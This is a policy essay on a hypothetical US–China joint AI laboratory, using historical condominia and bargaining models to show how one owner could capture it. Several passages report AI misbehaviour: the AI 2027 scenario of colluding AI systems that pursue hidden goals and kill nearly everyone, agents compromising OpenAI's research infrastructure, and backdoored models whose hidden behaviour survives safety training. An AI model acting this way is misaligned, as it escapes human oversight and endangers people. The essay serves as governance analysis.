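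The rules on training are unequal in the same way. If India joined and one of its laboratories wanted to train a model with more than 10^22 operations, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve. That threshold is about one four-hundredth of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1. Sales of advanced chips would need approval from the treaty's technical body, and either council member could block them. If the council found that a country had broken the rules, it could recommend sanctions or require that country to hand over hardware.

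The article on enforcement would let members restrict trade with a state that seemed to be building superintelligence, freeze its assets and, as a last resort, attack the facilities. Members would have to limit the harm, explain their actions publicly and stop once the forbidden work stopped. If one of the council's two members carried out the attack, it could use its own vote to block a council finding that the attack was disproportionate.

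The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep the weapons it denied to others, while MIRI's proposed ban on superintelligence would bind the United States and China as strictly as anyone else. The two countries would therefore have less to divide than joint owners of a laboratory would. They would still have an advantage, because their companies trained most of the models that exceed the proposed limits. A country that had not trained such a model before MIRI's treaty took effect could not do so afterward, much as a country that had not tested a bomb by 1967 could not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a nuclear-weapon state.

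MIRI would presumably answer that extinction is worse than inequality, and if the danger is as great as it believes, that is right. It is less clear whether enough other governments would accept rules that only the US and China could change. France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and each had good reasons.

### The argument about a G2 world

Talk of a "G2", or Group of Two, goes back to the 2000s, when the American economist Fred Bergsten urged Washington and Beijing to lead the world economy together. Wen Jiabao, then China's premier, rejected the idea in 2009. It returned in 2025, when Trump called his meeting with Xi in South Korea a "G2 meeting" and said the two countries could work together for their own benefit and the world's, according to the Indian news agency PTI.

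In March 2026, a reporter from the American network NBC asked China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, whether China would accept such a format. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's transcript, *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press* (2026), Wang replied that there are more than 190 countries and that China does not accept "the logic that the world can be run by major countries". He proposed an "equal and orderly multipolar world", in which major countries would take on more responsibilities.

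China's reluctance to be seen as one of two superpowers probably reflects a real interest as well as diplomatic politeness. Mastny notes that the Soviet Union was long reluctant to accept that there were two superpowers, because the idea implied that it had something in common with its capitalist rival. The term was always more popular with critics of the superpowers than with the superpowers themselves. China has a practical reason for similar reluctance, since it presents itself as the friend of poorer countries. In July 2026 it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which García Herrero describes as centred on open-source models and the Global South. If China visibly joined Washington in rationing AI, it would lose much of its goodwill among those countries.

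In *The G-2 Reality* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Zheng Wang argues that a G2 world already exists, but without joint government. Each country, he writes, is strong enough to deny the other control, and neither can shut the other out. The United States can no longer count on its aircraft operating freely near Taiwan, while China cannot drive the US Navy from the western Pacific. American chip controls slowed Chinese companies but pushed them to develop their own products. China's 2025 limits on rare-earth exports hurt American manufacturers but gave them a reason to find other suppliers.

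If this picture is accurate, the two countries are unlikely to collude on a grand scale, because blocking each other leaves them little capacity to run the world together. Zheng Wang does see a role for joint management of narrower matters. At their May summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to create boards of trade and investment, through which the two governments would continually negotiate their economic disputes. Countries that compete with either of them for exports have a stake in what the boards decide.

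García Herrero, writing from a European perspective in September, was more pessimistic. She expected the United States and China to manage their AI incidents between themselves as a G2, with an American-led club for allies, a Chinese-led club for the Global South, and a European Union that writes rules for products it does not make. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had endorsed slowing AI development that month, and eight EU countries had called for control of frontier models at the UN. García Herrero found no sign that either appeal had affected the summit between Trump and Xi.

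In her forecast, the two governments would exclude others without much collusion. They would ignore Europe rather than conspire against it, and their clubs would compete for members. A small country would find that world uncomfortable but could still turn to either power. Sharma (2026), in *US-China Ties*, sees much the same indifference from an Indian perspective. He thinks only China really matters to Washington now, because no other country can truly hurt it.

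Others think that the two countries do too little together. Kennedy (2026), in *The U.S.-China Summit*, compared the modest aims of the September meeting with the world's problems and saw a growing vacuum of leadership. Kishore Mahbubani and Li Li, in The Straits Times' *Can a G-2 order work in a multilateral world?* (2026), called for US–Chinese coordination and leadership, "not co-hegemony". That distinction is appealing but hard to write into the charter of a laboratory, where the same vote can decide both what is safe and who may have it.

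On 19 November, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen, the first time the three countries' leaders had met together in person. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) quotes Xi telling the others that "major countries shoulder special responsibilities", which is close to Bull's account of how great powers justify their privileges.

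The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued at their summit did not mention the wars in Ukraine or Iran, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). But they did pledge to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts. The International Criminal Court has had a warrant out for Putin's arrest since 2023. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," said Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute.

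With a third leader present, the Shenzhen meeting looks more like a concert of several powers than a condominium of two, and one vague declaration is weak evidence of either. Still, the three governments made a clear pledge to resist an outside court, which required no concession from any of them, but could not agree on arms control, where each would have had to give something up.

### Governments against citizens, and machines against both

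Two governments might also agree at the expense of their own people. After 1815 the European powers sometimes cooperated in this way. At Troppau in 1820, Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a right to intervene against revolutions in other states. Britain, whose government answered to a parliament, objected. The next year an Austrian army put down a constitutional government in Naples.

A joint laboratory could offer similar help less visibly. Each government might ask it for surveillance tools that companies at home had refused to build. An American court or congressional committee would find it hard to investigate an institution half controlled by China, and Chinese citizens would have even less recourse. The two governments would not need to share an ideology to benefit. The main obstacle is that each would learn a secret that could embarrass the other, and in Washington at least, a new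 president could expose the arrangement.

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025, describes collusion between the two countries' AI systems. It follows a race between a leading American company and a Chinese one, with two alternative endings. In the darker ending, each country comes to rely on an AI system that secretly pursues its own goals. The two systems negotiate a peace on their governments' behalf and jointly design a successor that is supposed to enforce the treaty for both countries. The successor actually serves the systems that designed it, and a few years later it kills nearly everyone.

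This is fiction written to make a risk vivid, and it depends on strong assumptions, including that governments would let a superhuman system negotiate for them without being able to check its aims. A critic cited in The Cairo Review similarly objects that such scenarios assume leaders who are "extremely cavalier" about the balance of power. The bargain nevertheless follows the same logic as the cartel, since two parties that would otherwise compete can both gain at the expense of those they are supposed to represent.

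In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems have separate origins and have to strike a deal. In a joint laboratory, Goldstein and Salib's American and Chinese versions would both come from one base model. A hidden flaw in that model could appear in both versions, so neither government could rely on its own version to catch the flaw in the other's. Fine-tuning would give the versions different politics but might not remove what they share.

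## What became of territories that great powers ruled jointly

Rival governments sometimes shared sovereignty over land, an arrangement called a condominium. The occupation zones in Germany and Korea were different, because the occupiers never claimed to own the land. Samuels (2008), in *Condominium Arrangements in International Practice*, traces the idea back to a thirteenth-century BC treaty between Egypt and the Hittite empire and places its heyday between the early nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries.

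States that share a condominium, or jointly ruled territory, have to settle who gives orders and what happens when one of them wants more, as the owners of a joint laboratory would. The treaties rarely show how this worked out, so it helps to compare the territories on four points: what the treaty provided, who ran daily affairs, who had soldiers or police there, and how the arrangement ended.

### Sudan: two flags and one governor

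Egypt ruled Sudan for most of the nineteenth century and lost it to a religious revolt in the 1880s. An army under British command, made up largely of Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers, reconquered it between 1896 and 1898. By then Britain controlled Egypt, having occupied it in 1882 and left its ruler, the khedive, on his throne.

Britain and Egypt signed an agreement on Sudan in Cairo on 19 January 1899. Its opening articles, reproduced in the British file *Printed papers on the political situation and military policy in Egypt* (1923), based Britain's share in the government on "right of conquest". The British and Egyptian flags would fly side by side, and a single governor-general would hold supreme military and civil command. Egypt's khedive would appoint him on Britain's recommendation and could dismiss him only with Britain's consent.

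Britain and Egypt could dismiss Sudan's governor-general only if they both agreed, which favoured Britain because it had chosen him. Later articles of their agreement, in *File of printed papers marked 'Egyptian negotiation' between Curzon and Adly Pasha*, let him make laws by proclamation. He had to notify both governments but did not need their approval, and new Egyptian laws applied in Sudan only if he proclaimed them. An article in The Spectator, a London weekly, approvingly described his powers as wider than those of the Viceroy of India.

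Britain and Egypt ruled Sudan jointly, but every governor-general was British. According to *The Anglo-Egyptian Condominium over the Sudan*, a Foreign Office research paper, the governors-general took political direction from London and gave all the senior posts to Britons, while Egyptians and later Sudanese filled the lower ones. The Egyptian cabinet did have to approve the annual budget. According to the paper, Britain chose joint rule because outright colonisation would have brought protests from France and other powers.

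Britain had control of Sudan from the start, whereas a partner with a growing technical lead might gain it gradually after signing. In August 1898 the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, instructed Lord Cromer, Britain's representative in Cairo, to tell the Egyptians that Britain expected them to follow any advice it gave on Sudan. Samuels, who quotes the instruction, concludes that joint administration has to be divided so that neither state ends up with sole control in practice.

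Egypt supplied most of the troops in Sudan, but this gave it little power, because the first three governors-general were British officers who also commanded the Egyptian army. In November 1924 Egyptian nationalists shot the third of them, Sir Lee Stack, in Cairo. Britain demanded that Egypt withdraw its troops from Sudan within 24 hours. Some Sudanese soldiers in Khartoum mutinied, and British troops defeated them. Britain then raised a new Sudanese force under British officers. The 1899 agreement on joint rule stayed in force, and the Egyptian flag still flew in Sudan.

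Egypt's formal rights in Sudan still gave it some influence. A 1936 treaty let some Egyptian troops return. In 1951 Egypt cancelled the 1899 agreement and proclaimed its king ruler of Sudan, but the British administration continued to govern. Still, neither country could settle Sudan's future without the other, and in 1953 they agreed to let the Sudanese decide. Egypt expected them to choose union, and the party that favoured union won the election. Once in office, however, it chose independence, which came on 1 January 1956.

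British officials studied the Sudanese arrangement again while Britain was negotiating with China over Hong Kong. A Foreign Office minute, *Future of Hong Kong* (1983), described it as a precedent of a sort for what Britain wanted, which was practical control over a territory that a neighbouring state claimed. The officials added that Britain's authority in Sudan had been "absolute" in practice because Britain dominated Egypt. Britain had no such influence over China, so they thought the same formula would produce an "unworkable division of power" in Hong Kong. On their reading, the Sudanese arrangement worked only because one partner was much stronger. Between near equals, as the United States and China would be, the same rules would probably lead to deadlock.

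### Schleswig-Holstein: from partners to enemies in twenty months

Austria and Prussia, the two strongest German states and near equals, fought together against Denmark in 1864 for the duchies of Schleswig, Holstein and Lauenburg, at the base of the Danish peninsula. In the Treaty of Vienna that October, the Danish king gave up his rights in the duchies to both victors jointly, leaving them to decide what to do with the land.

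Austria, which had no border with the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein, was willing to make them a new German state under a local claimant, the Duke of Augustenburg. Prussia lay nearby and wanted to control them itself, along with the harbour at Kiel. The two powers each sent a commissioner to govern jointly, but the commissioners soon quarrelled over the duke's supporters.

In August 1865 Austria and Prussia signed the Gastein Convention, which kept their sovereignty over the duchies joint but gave Prussia the administration of Schleswig, in the north, and Austria that of Holstein, in the south. Austria also sold Prussia its share of Lauenburg. The division ended the daily friction, but it left Austrian-run Holstein between Prussian territory and Prussian-run Schleswig. Prussia also gained the right to use military roads through Holstein, so the stronger power had soldiers both around and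 inside Austria's half.

Samuels says that the conservative ideology Austria and Prussia shared helped their partnership, and suggests that a similar bond would improve other condominia. That reading is generous, given that the arrangement lasted less than two years. He argues more convincingly that separate administration could work only between states that trusted each other, since neither could see what the other was doing in its own half.

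By April 1866 Prussia had an alliance with Italy that would apply only if war began within three months. On 1 June Austria referred the future of the duchies to the German Confederation, the league of German states, where it expected support. Prussia called this a breach of the Gastein Convention and marched into Holstein, and the outnumbered Austrian garrison left without a fight. War began within days, and Prussia won in seven weeks. In the Treaty of Prague that August, Austria transferred its rights in the duchies to Prussia, which annexed them the following January. The treaty promised the people of northern Schleswig a vote on joining Denmark, but Prussia and Austria dropped the promise in 1878, and the vote took place only in 1920, after Germany's defeat in the First World War.

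The duchies were probably more the trigger for this war than its cause. Austria and Prussia were competing to lead Germany and might well have fought over something else if they had never shared Schleswig-Holstein. But joint rule gave them a steady supply of disputes, put their troops close together, and gave Prussia a legal complaint to act on when it was ready.

### Samoa: a neutral judge and three navies

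In March 1889 German, American and British crews were watching one another from warships in the harbour of Apia, Samoa's main town, while Samoan factions fought over the kingship. A hurricane wrecked six of the German and American ships. Three months later the three governments signed an act in Berlin. It recognised Samoa as independent and neutral and barred each of them from controlling it alone.

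Samuels calls Samoa a "false condominium" because the three powers never claimed sovereignty, and its legal form was closer to a joint protectorate. They had nonetheless taken over much of its government. The act restored a king they had approved and created a supreme court under a single chief justice. The three powers would choose him together, and if they could not agree, the king of Sweden and Norway would choose. The chief justice would also rule on disputes over the Samoan kingship.

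In Samoa, a neutral procedure was a sensible answer to deadlock, and it did produce a decision. The king died in 1898, and the chief justice, an American, ruled for the king's young son against Mata'afa Iosefo, a chief with far more Samoan support and the backing of German officials. Mata'afa's warriors drove the new king's supporters out of Apia. In the spring of 1899 British and American ships shelled Mata'afa's positions, and their sailors fought on land beside the new king's men. Neither the Samoans who lost nor their German backers had accepted the ruling, and there was no joint force to impose it.

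The three governments then abolished the kingship and, in December 1899, divided the islands, as they could have done in 1889. Germany took the west and the United States the east, while Britain withdrew in return for concessions elsewhere, including in the Solomon Islands. No Samoan was a party to the deal. Four months later, the chiefs of Tutuila, the main eastern island, signed a deed ceding it to the United States, and those of the Manu'a islands did the same in 1904. Partition ended the quarrel between the powers at the Samoans' expense, so in this case deadlock led to collusion.

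### The New Hebrides: two of everything

Britain and France both had settlers in the New Hebrides, a chain of Pacific islands that is now Vanuatu. Neither wanted to leave the islands to the other, and both wanted to keep out a third power. In October 1906 they signed a convention establishing joint rule. They negotiated a fuller protocol in 1914, which replaced the convention in 1922.

Under these treaties each power governed its own citizens, and the two governed the islanders together. Each sent a resident commissioner, and both commissioners had to sign ordinary legislation. According to *New Hebrides Condominium*, a British official brief from about 1979, Britain and France each ran their own schools, police and most medical services, while a joint administration handled the post, public works and customs. Both languages and both currencies were official. Each police force had its own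 uniform and answered to its own country's commissioner.

In the New Hebrides, a Joint Court with a British judge, a French judge and a neutral president dealt with land claims and other shared matters. Keith Woodward, who worked for the British administration in the islands from 1953 to 1978, writes in *A Political Memoir of the Anglo-French Condominium of the New Hebrides* (2014) that the president's post lapsed in 1939. The British and French judges carried on without a president for four decades, perhaps because the two governments had few disputes they wanted a judge to settle.

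The islanders were nationals of neither power. When some began to travel further abroad in the 1960s, they carried an identity card signed by both commissioners, which foreign immigration officers often did not recognise. The commissioners promised them a document that looked like a passport. Woodward explains that the commissioners could do no more because the islanders could not be citizens of a state that did not exist.

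Samuels regards the New Hebrides as the best example of a colonial condominium, and praises how long it lasted and its use of local traditions. Woodward remembers friendly relations between the two residencies, light taxes and no agitation for change when he arrived. Around 1954 a French official telephoned to ask whether the British would mind if the French flag flew from higher ground than theirs, which went against an old understanding. Woodward, then very junior, said they would not, without consulting anyone.

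But joint rule was slow even at its most important work. European companies and settlers claimed at least a third of the land. The Joint Court, whose main task was to judge those claims, opened in 1910 but did not hear its first until 1927, by which time settlers had long been running plantations on much of the land. After the First World War the two governments considered partition, or a swap in which one would leave in return for territory elsewhere. Both options looked difficult, so they continued to rule jointly.

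Political reform went only as fast as the more reluctant power allowed. In 1953 the islands had no representative body. The advisory council that the two powers created in 1957 had four British, four French and four islander members, for a population of roughly 60,000 of whom perhaps 1,500 were European. By custom, each commissioner accepted the other's nominees. Britain later proposed a council that could make laws, but France resisted until 1975, arguing that the islanders were not ready. Woodward concedes that France may have been right about that, but he had wanted to start early so that the islanders could gain experience before they demanded independence, as a nationalist party was already doing by 1975.

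In 1977 Britain and France promised that Vanuatu would become independent in 1980, but they did not create a single public service until January 1979. The separate British and French schools had helped produce separate political parties, one mainly English-speaking and others mainly French-speaking. The mainly English-speaking party boycotted the election of November 1977, and it took another year to form a government with equal numbers of English- and French-speaking ministers. In 1980 rebels on the island of Santo, supported by some French settlers, declared their own independence. British and French troops arrived but did not put down the revolt. Vanuatu became independent on 30 July, and soldiers from Papua New Guinea ended the rebellion for the new government a few weeks later.

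### The places that lasted

A few shared territories have caused their owners almost no trouble. In 1278 the bishop of Urgell, in Catalonia, and the count of Foix, in what is now southern France, settled a feud by sharing lordship over the valleys of Andorra. The count's half eventually passed to the French crown and then to the president of the Republic, while the bishop's successors kept the other half. The Andorrans paid tribute to both lords and, from 1419, had their own council, which helped govern the valleys. A constitution in 1993 made Andorra a sovereign state, with the bishop and the French president as joint heads of state.

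Samuels does not count Andorra as a condominium in the strict sense, because one of its lords was a bishop rather than a state. Perkins (2014), in *Edification from the Andorran Model*, counts it as a condominium that has lasted more than eight centuries, and he is optimistic about using the form elsewhere. For a laboratory, the legal question matters less than why Andorra survived. It was poor and hard to reach for most of its history, and neither lord governed it much.

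Pheasant Island, in the river Bidasoa between France and Spain, is smaller than a football pitch and has no inhabitants. The two countries take turns administering it for six months at a time. Each decides alone during its turn, so neither has a veto. This works because nothing either country could do there in six months would matter to the other. An owner with sole control of an AI laboratory for six months, however, could train a model or copy the weights of all the laboratory's models.

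These cases suggest that joint rule survives where there is little to gain by ending it, but it also lasted in one territory with a valuable resource. In 1816 Prussia and the Netherlands could not agree who owned a zinc mine at Moresnet, near Aachen, so they ruled the village around it jointly. Belgium took over the Dutch share after becoming independent in 1830. Two commissioners supervised a local mayor, and the French legal codes in force in 1815 remained until both governments agreed to change them. Residents enjoyed low taxes and cheap goods. The arrangement lasted almost a century, continuing well after the mine was exhausted.

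So a territory's value cannot fully explain whether a power seized it, because seizing it also carried risks. For Prussia, taking the small village of Moresnet meant a quarrel with Belgium, whose neutrality several great powers had guaranteed. Once Germany had invaded Belgium in 1914 for other reasons, taking Moresnet added no further risk, and Germany annexed it in 1915. Belgium received the territory under the peace treaty of 1919.

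| Outcome | Territory | Who ran daily affairs | Who had force on the ground | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Sudan, 1899–1956 | British governor-general and senior staff | Egyptian army under British command; from 1925 a Sudanese force under British officers | Independence |
| War | Schleswig-Holstein, 1864–66 | Both powers, then one duchy each | Both armies, with Prussia's much closer | Prussia annexed it |
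| Partition | Samoa, 1889–99 | A Samoan king and foreign officials | Three navies and rival Samoan forces | Germany and the United States divided it |
| Duplication | New Hebrides, 1906–80 | Two national administrations and a joint one | Two police forces | Independence |
| Stability | Moresnet, 1816–1915 | A mayor under two commissioners | Police from both states | Germany annexed it during a wider war |
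| Stability | Andorra, since 1278 | Mostly Andorrans | Neither lord kept a permanent garrison | Sovereign since 1993, still with two heads |
| Stability | Pheasant Island | France and Spain in turn | Neither has a garrison | Still shared |

Control of the soldiers and police explains more of what happened in jointly ruled territories than the wording of the treaties does. In Sudan, the British and Egyptian flags had equal status, but Britain commanded the army. In the New Hebrides, Britain and France each had a small police force that neither wanted to use against the other, and they ran duplicate administrations for seventy years.

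### How far the record can be trusted

The record probably makes joint rule look worse than it is. Samuels points out that states have usually turned to a condominium only after failing to agree on anything else. Powers that got along well had easier ways to settle a border. He cites the British jurist Hersch Lauterpacht, who observed that a condominium may be practicable only between states that understand each other well enough not to need one. Austria and Prussia were rivals long before 1864, so their war does not prove that sharing a territory makes rivals fight. Judging that would require knowing what the same governments would have done without the treaty.

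This bias matters less for a US–China laboratory, because nobody would propose one if the two countries trusted each other. The laboratory would start from the same kind of dispute as most of the territories did, so their failures are a reasonable guide to the conditions it would face, even if they are a poor guide to joint ownership between friendly countries.

Definitions can bias the record the other way, in favor of joint rule. Samuels sets Samoa aside as a false condominium and criticizes the arrangement in Sudan for never giving joint sovereignty real meaning. Both descriptions are fair. But if an arrangement stops counting as joint whenever one partner dominates it, the record will exclude every case of capture, and joint rule will look safer than it is. Anyone who signs a charter for shared control needs to know how often control under such charters was not shared in practice.

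### Land and laboratories

When Germany and the United States divided Samoa, each got only some of the islands. Model weights can be copied, so two owners who dissolved a shared laboratory could both leave with every model it had trained. That should make a separation less violent than the one in Schleswig-Holstein, at least over existing models. The chips and buildings would be as hard to divide as a harbour. The ability to train the next model would also be worth fighting over, because it could determine which side led afterwards.

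If the laboratory stood in one country, that country's police could lock the doors, leaving the other country in roughly the position of the Austrian garrison in Holstein. Two sites, one in each country, would make a seizure less useful, but neither side could watch what the other did in its own half, as under the Gastein Convention. Two complete sets of staff and equipment would be safer still, but expensive and slow, as in the New Hebrides.

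The inhabitants of Sudan and the New Hebrides eventually won independence from both ruling powers. The people most affected by an AI laboratory would live outside it, spread across other countries, and could not declare it independent. Its researchers could resign, but they would have no claim to govern it. The United States and China could therefore ignore outside opinion for longer than Britain and France did in the New Hebrides.

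The jointly ruled territories that stayed stable least resemble a shared AI laboratory. Andorra and Pheasant Island had almost nothing to seize. Moresnet had valuable zinc, but a private company mined and sold it, so Prussia and Belgium never had to decide which of them could use the metal, or for what.

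## How a technical lead could hand the laboratory to one side

Britain ran Sudan for half a century under a treaty that gave Egypt's flag equal standing with Britain's. A joint laboratory could end up the same way. Its council would still meet and its charter would still promise both governments an equal say, but one government would make the decisions. A government has captured the laboratory if, whenever the two disagree, the laboratory does what that government wants.

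Capture differs from breakout, in which one partner leaves the arrangement, openly or secretly, to build more advanced AI alone. But the possibility of breakout can lead to capture. An owner that could manage well without the laboratory can hint that it might leave, and a partner that depends on the laboratory then has to accept its terms. A technical lead therefore matters even if the leader never uses it against its partner.

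### Buildings, power and staff

A government that hosted the laboratory's chips could gain control without sending in the police. It would issue the visas, decide which foreigners could enter a secure building and control the electricity supply. It could refuse visas to its partner's best engineers on ordinary security grounds without breaking the charter, and its own people would take over their work. Britain was in a weak position similar to the partner's under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, when it shared in the atomic bomb project but the main plants were in the United States.

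Employees would also remain subject to their own governments. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work, and Americans with security clearances have legal duties to the US government. Each owner would have this hold over its own nationals, so the one with more of them in key jobs would benefit more.

Some of those jobs are not senior. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company discovered in July 2026 that its own AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI temporarily shut down the service on which it trained models, then restored it with tight restrictions. Administrators with the access to do this in a joint laboratory could stop every project in it, whatever the council had decided.

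### Copying the weights and learning the methods

Under Goldstein and Salib's plan, both owners would receive the finished models, so neither would need to steal them. The files worth copying would be those the laboratory had not handed over, such as half-trained models, versions without safety restrictions, training code and records of failed experiments. Records of failures are valuable because they help other researchers avoid using chips on the same experiments.

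If both owners stole these files, the one with more chips would gain more, since training a copied model further requires chips. But theft could also help a trailing owner catch up, so a laboratory that both sides stole from might stay more balanced than one with perfect security. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, advises the US government to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

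The knowledge researchers take home may be worth more than the files. In autumn 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, study how fast its research was moving. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If a written description of a company's methods could help its rivals that much, working beside its staff every day would help them far more.

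The less advanced side would have more to learn, but a country would gain more from the lessons if its own companies had enough chips to apply them at once. These two effects might favor different countries, since American companies have more chips than Chinese ones. If the trailing side caught up, it would no longer need its partner and could credibly threaten to leave. Firms that set up joint companies with competitors face the same risk.

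### Influence over how the model is trained

An owner could also gain control through the model. Training involves many decisions that a council would never see, such as which documents to include, which answers to reward and which tests to run. The group that writes the tests largely determines what the laboratory counts as progress. If American staff wrote most of the tests, the joint model would improve fastest at whatever they had thought to measure, even if everyone acted in good faith.

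A hostile employee could also plant a hidden behaviour. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to act normally until a particular cue appeared, and found that later safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. A behaviour planted in the shared base model could therefore survive in the version the other government relied on. Inspecting the weights would be a weak defence. Scher and colleagues point out that developers cannot set a model's goals by adjusting its weights by hand, and that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice.

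Equal numbers of American and Chinese researchers would not guarantee equal influence either. By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 days for every day a human researcher worked, according to the September report. In a laboratory that relied on agents this much, the people who wrote the agents' standing instructions and read their logs might have more influence than everyone else on the staff.

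### When running models becomes research

The equal split of inference compute in Goldstein and Salib's plan would matter even more if some copies of the model did AI research. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used a little over $600 of agent time a day in mid-August and $2,400 by October. Each chip running an agent adds to the research effort, so a country with more inference compute could also improve its models faster.

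According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, one of Anthropic's scenarios is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors and only computing power limits the pace. The owner with more chips would then progress faster, even if both had started with identical models and equally good scientists. The charter's equal split of chips would cover only those that each government had declared.

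### Why a lead may now grow

Technical leads have usually been hard to keep, because copying an idea is easier than having it first. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that, if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A lead of that size could be enough to dominate a partnership if better AI systems sped up their owner's research, because the leader would then pull further ahead each year. It would not be enough if it stayed the same.

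Several developers reported in 2026 that AI was speeding up their work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measured how often agents finished tasks that researchers gave them. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). Part of the rise may be due to researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate.

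Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for running models. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas they examined from GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's models, but said that Codex, its coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

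At Anthropic, Claude led 26 per cent of research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, by the company's own index. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its earlier rate. That estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies, and it may not hold for research with less clear goals. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it continuing over the next year.

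A simple calculation shows what such figures could mean for a lead. Suppose that a developer working with last year's AI tools works at last year's speed. Better tools then make the lead grow at a rate *g* a year, while leaks, publications and imitation shrink it at a rate *k*. After *t* years, a lead that began at *L* has become

L × e^((g − k)t)

If 80 per cent of METR's 1.9-fold speed-up comes from AI, *g* is about 0.7. With the lower estimate of a 1.4-fold speed-up, *g* is about 0.3. The table starts with a six-month lead, measured in months of progress at the old speed.

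| Growth from better tools (g) | Catching up (k) | Lead after one year | Lead after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 0.3 | 0 | 8 months | 11 months |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 4 months | 3 months |

The lead doubles every year in the first row and halves in about two years in the last. These numbers are rough, and nobody has measured *k* well. It may fall if companies publish less, or rise if trailing companies can buy access to the leader's agents. Other limits could slow the leader. In its September report, OpenAI expects computing power and the tasks hardest to automate to become more important bottlenecks as agents take over the other tasks. In the six months before the report, more than half of its agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

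If the laboratory shared every model, both owners would have the same tools, and neither would gain speed from having better AI than the other. One side could still take the lead by having more chips or by keeping an improvement to itself.

### A promise that nobody can enforce

A growing lead could break up the partnership even if neither owner had cheated. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides would prefer fails because a partner that expects to grow stronger cannot bind itself to keep it.

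Suppose that the laboratory and everything it will produce are worth 100 to each owner, and that each would lose 10 by fighting over it, win or lose. The fight could be a war, a seizure of the buildings, or a break-up with sabotage and sanctions. If each side has an even chance of winning, each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting. Both are better off with any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40.

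Now suppose that one owner's chance of winning will rise to 0.8 next year. It could then expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a fight and would accept no less in a deal, leaving its partner at most 30. The partner can get 40 by fighting today. The rising owner might promise it 45, and both would be better off if the promise held. But no court could enforce the promise, and next year the rising owner would have a strong incentive to ask for new terms. The partner can foresee this, so it fights now.

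The deal breaks once the rising owner's chance of winning passes 0.7. At that point it can secure 60 by force, leaving the 40 its partner can get by fighting today. The shift from 0.5 to 0.7 is worth 20, the same as the two sides' combined cost of fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, proves a general version of this result. Bargaining breaks down when the amount one side can secure by force grows from one period to the next by more than the two sides save by not fighting.

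The next table shows how the breaking point depends on the details of the model. In every row, each side can get 40 by fighting today.

| Assumption | Deal breaks when the rival's chance passes |
|---|---|
| A fight costs each side 10 | 0.70 |
| A fight destroys a fifth of the stake, whoever wins | 0.75 |
| A fight costs each side 10, and the rival can hand over the whole first year's benefits now | 0.77 |
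| The same, but once stronger the rival takes all it can | 0.57 |

The second row follows Powell, who treats the cost of war as a share of the prize. The last two rows assume that the laboratory yields 10 a year and both owners value next year's benefits at 90 per cent of this year's. The final row is closest to Fearon's model, in which the stronger side leaves the weaker one just enough to keep it from fighting. In that row, a rise of seven points is enough to break the deal, so the weaker side's position depends heavily on how generous it expects its partner to be.

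Neither owner in this example is mistaken about anything. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect its rival ever to attack. Good inspections would therefore not solve the problem, and they could even hasten the break-up by showing a trailing owner how fast it was falling behind.

The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If the rising owner's chance went up by 10 points a year for three years, no step would be worth more than the 20 that the two owners save by not fighting, so they could adjust their shares each year. A lead that doubled every year would be harder to accommodate because most of the change would come in the last step.

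An advantage for whoever moves first creates a similar danger. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace but cannot trust each other not to shoot first. Suppose an owner has a 62 per cent chance of winning control if it locks its partner out of the systems first, and a 38 per cent chance if its partner does so. The 24-point gap is larger than the combined costs of a fight, which are 20 points, so under any division of the stake at least one owner would gain by moving first. Fearon doubts that such advantages often cause wars by themselves, because European governments lived with the same military technology for years before war broke out in 1914. He thinks they make other disputes harder to settle.

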